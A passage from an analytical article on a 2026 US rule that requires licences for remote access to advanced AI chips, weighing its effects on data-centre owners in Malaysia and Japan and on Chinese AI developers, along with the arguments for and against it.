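Garcia Herrero expects owners with Chinese links to suffer most, since their main tenants need licences and they cannot use the American exemption. Bridge and another operator, DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and both depend heavily on ByteDance. American private equity firms own four of the ten and were considering selling them. They would probably get lower prices now. American cloud companies could gain if they take over the space that Chinese tenants leave, and Oracle might use some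 of those buildings.

The effects also reach Japan, where some deals were already under review in November. Datasection's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit, so the company almost certainly needs a licence by 17 February to keep serving Tencent on the same scale. The licence requirement applies even though Japan is not one of the five countries, because it depends on the customer.

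BIS will decide on these licences case by case, which is a more favourable standard than the presumption of denial for B200s going to China. But how BIS applies the standard matters more. It may refuse nearly every large application, or it could offer licences in exchange for concessions. Garcia Herrero thinks much will depend on talks between the US and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January.

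Chinese AI developers have mainly lost training capacity. Lau's warning that the next Hunyuan model may be late was one of several from the industry. It is too soon to measure the damage, because models released in November finished most of their training before the rule existed.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The main argument of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is consistency. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipments. A model trained in Malaysia is the same as one trained in Shenzhen, so a control that covers only the location of the chips doesn't delay anyone who can afford to rent them abroad. The estimate that China rents almost a quarter of its computing power abroad and the size of Tencent's lease both support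 this argument.

In the rule, BIS also says that an army or intelligence service could use advanced models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS has not shown that Tencent or any other named customer used rented chips for these purposes. It is concerned that a capable model can serve many uses once it exists, and that a cloud company cannot take it back.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the end of a loophole that China had been "exploiting for years". He added that America's most advanced AI chips are not for sale to its main enemy. That is true of Nvidia's newest chips, but since January the US government had licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese buyers. It is hard to see why an H200 in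 an American company's building in Malaysia should be more dangerous than one in Shenzhen.

Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Caixin cited earlier reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reluctant to tighten controls on Nvidia's chips, and took the unusual authorship as a sign of fierce infighting. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That affair helps explain the timing, but Megaspeed is suspected of breaking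 the old rules, so the case supports better enforcement more than a ban on lawful rentals.

The harm to other countries is a stronger objection. A Malaysian or Singaporean company now needs American permission to buy chips even for local customers, while its American competitors in the same city do not. Governments in the region could reasonably see this as protection for American cloud companies. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The threat may secure their cooperation, but it also gives them a reason to look for other suppliers.

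Chinese chipmakers should benefit too, as Nvidia has long argued they do from export bans. Huawei's chips are too scarce for this to matter much at first, but over several years the extra orders and software work could make Chinese chips much better for training.

Renting also gave the US more control than selling does. After a few conversations with officials, Oracle could end Tencent's access to 100,000 chips by cancelling a contract. The roughly 10,000 H200s Tencent has received in China will keep working whatever the US decides.
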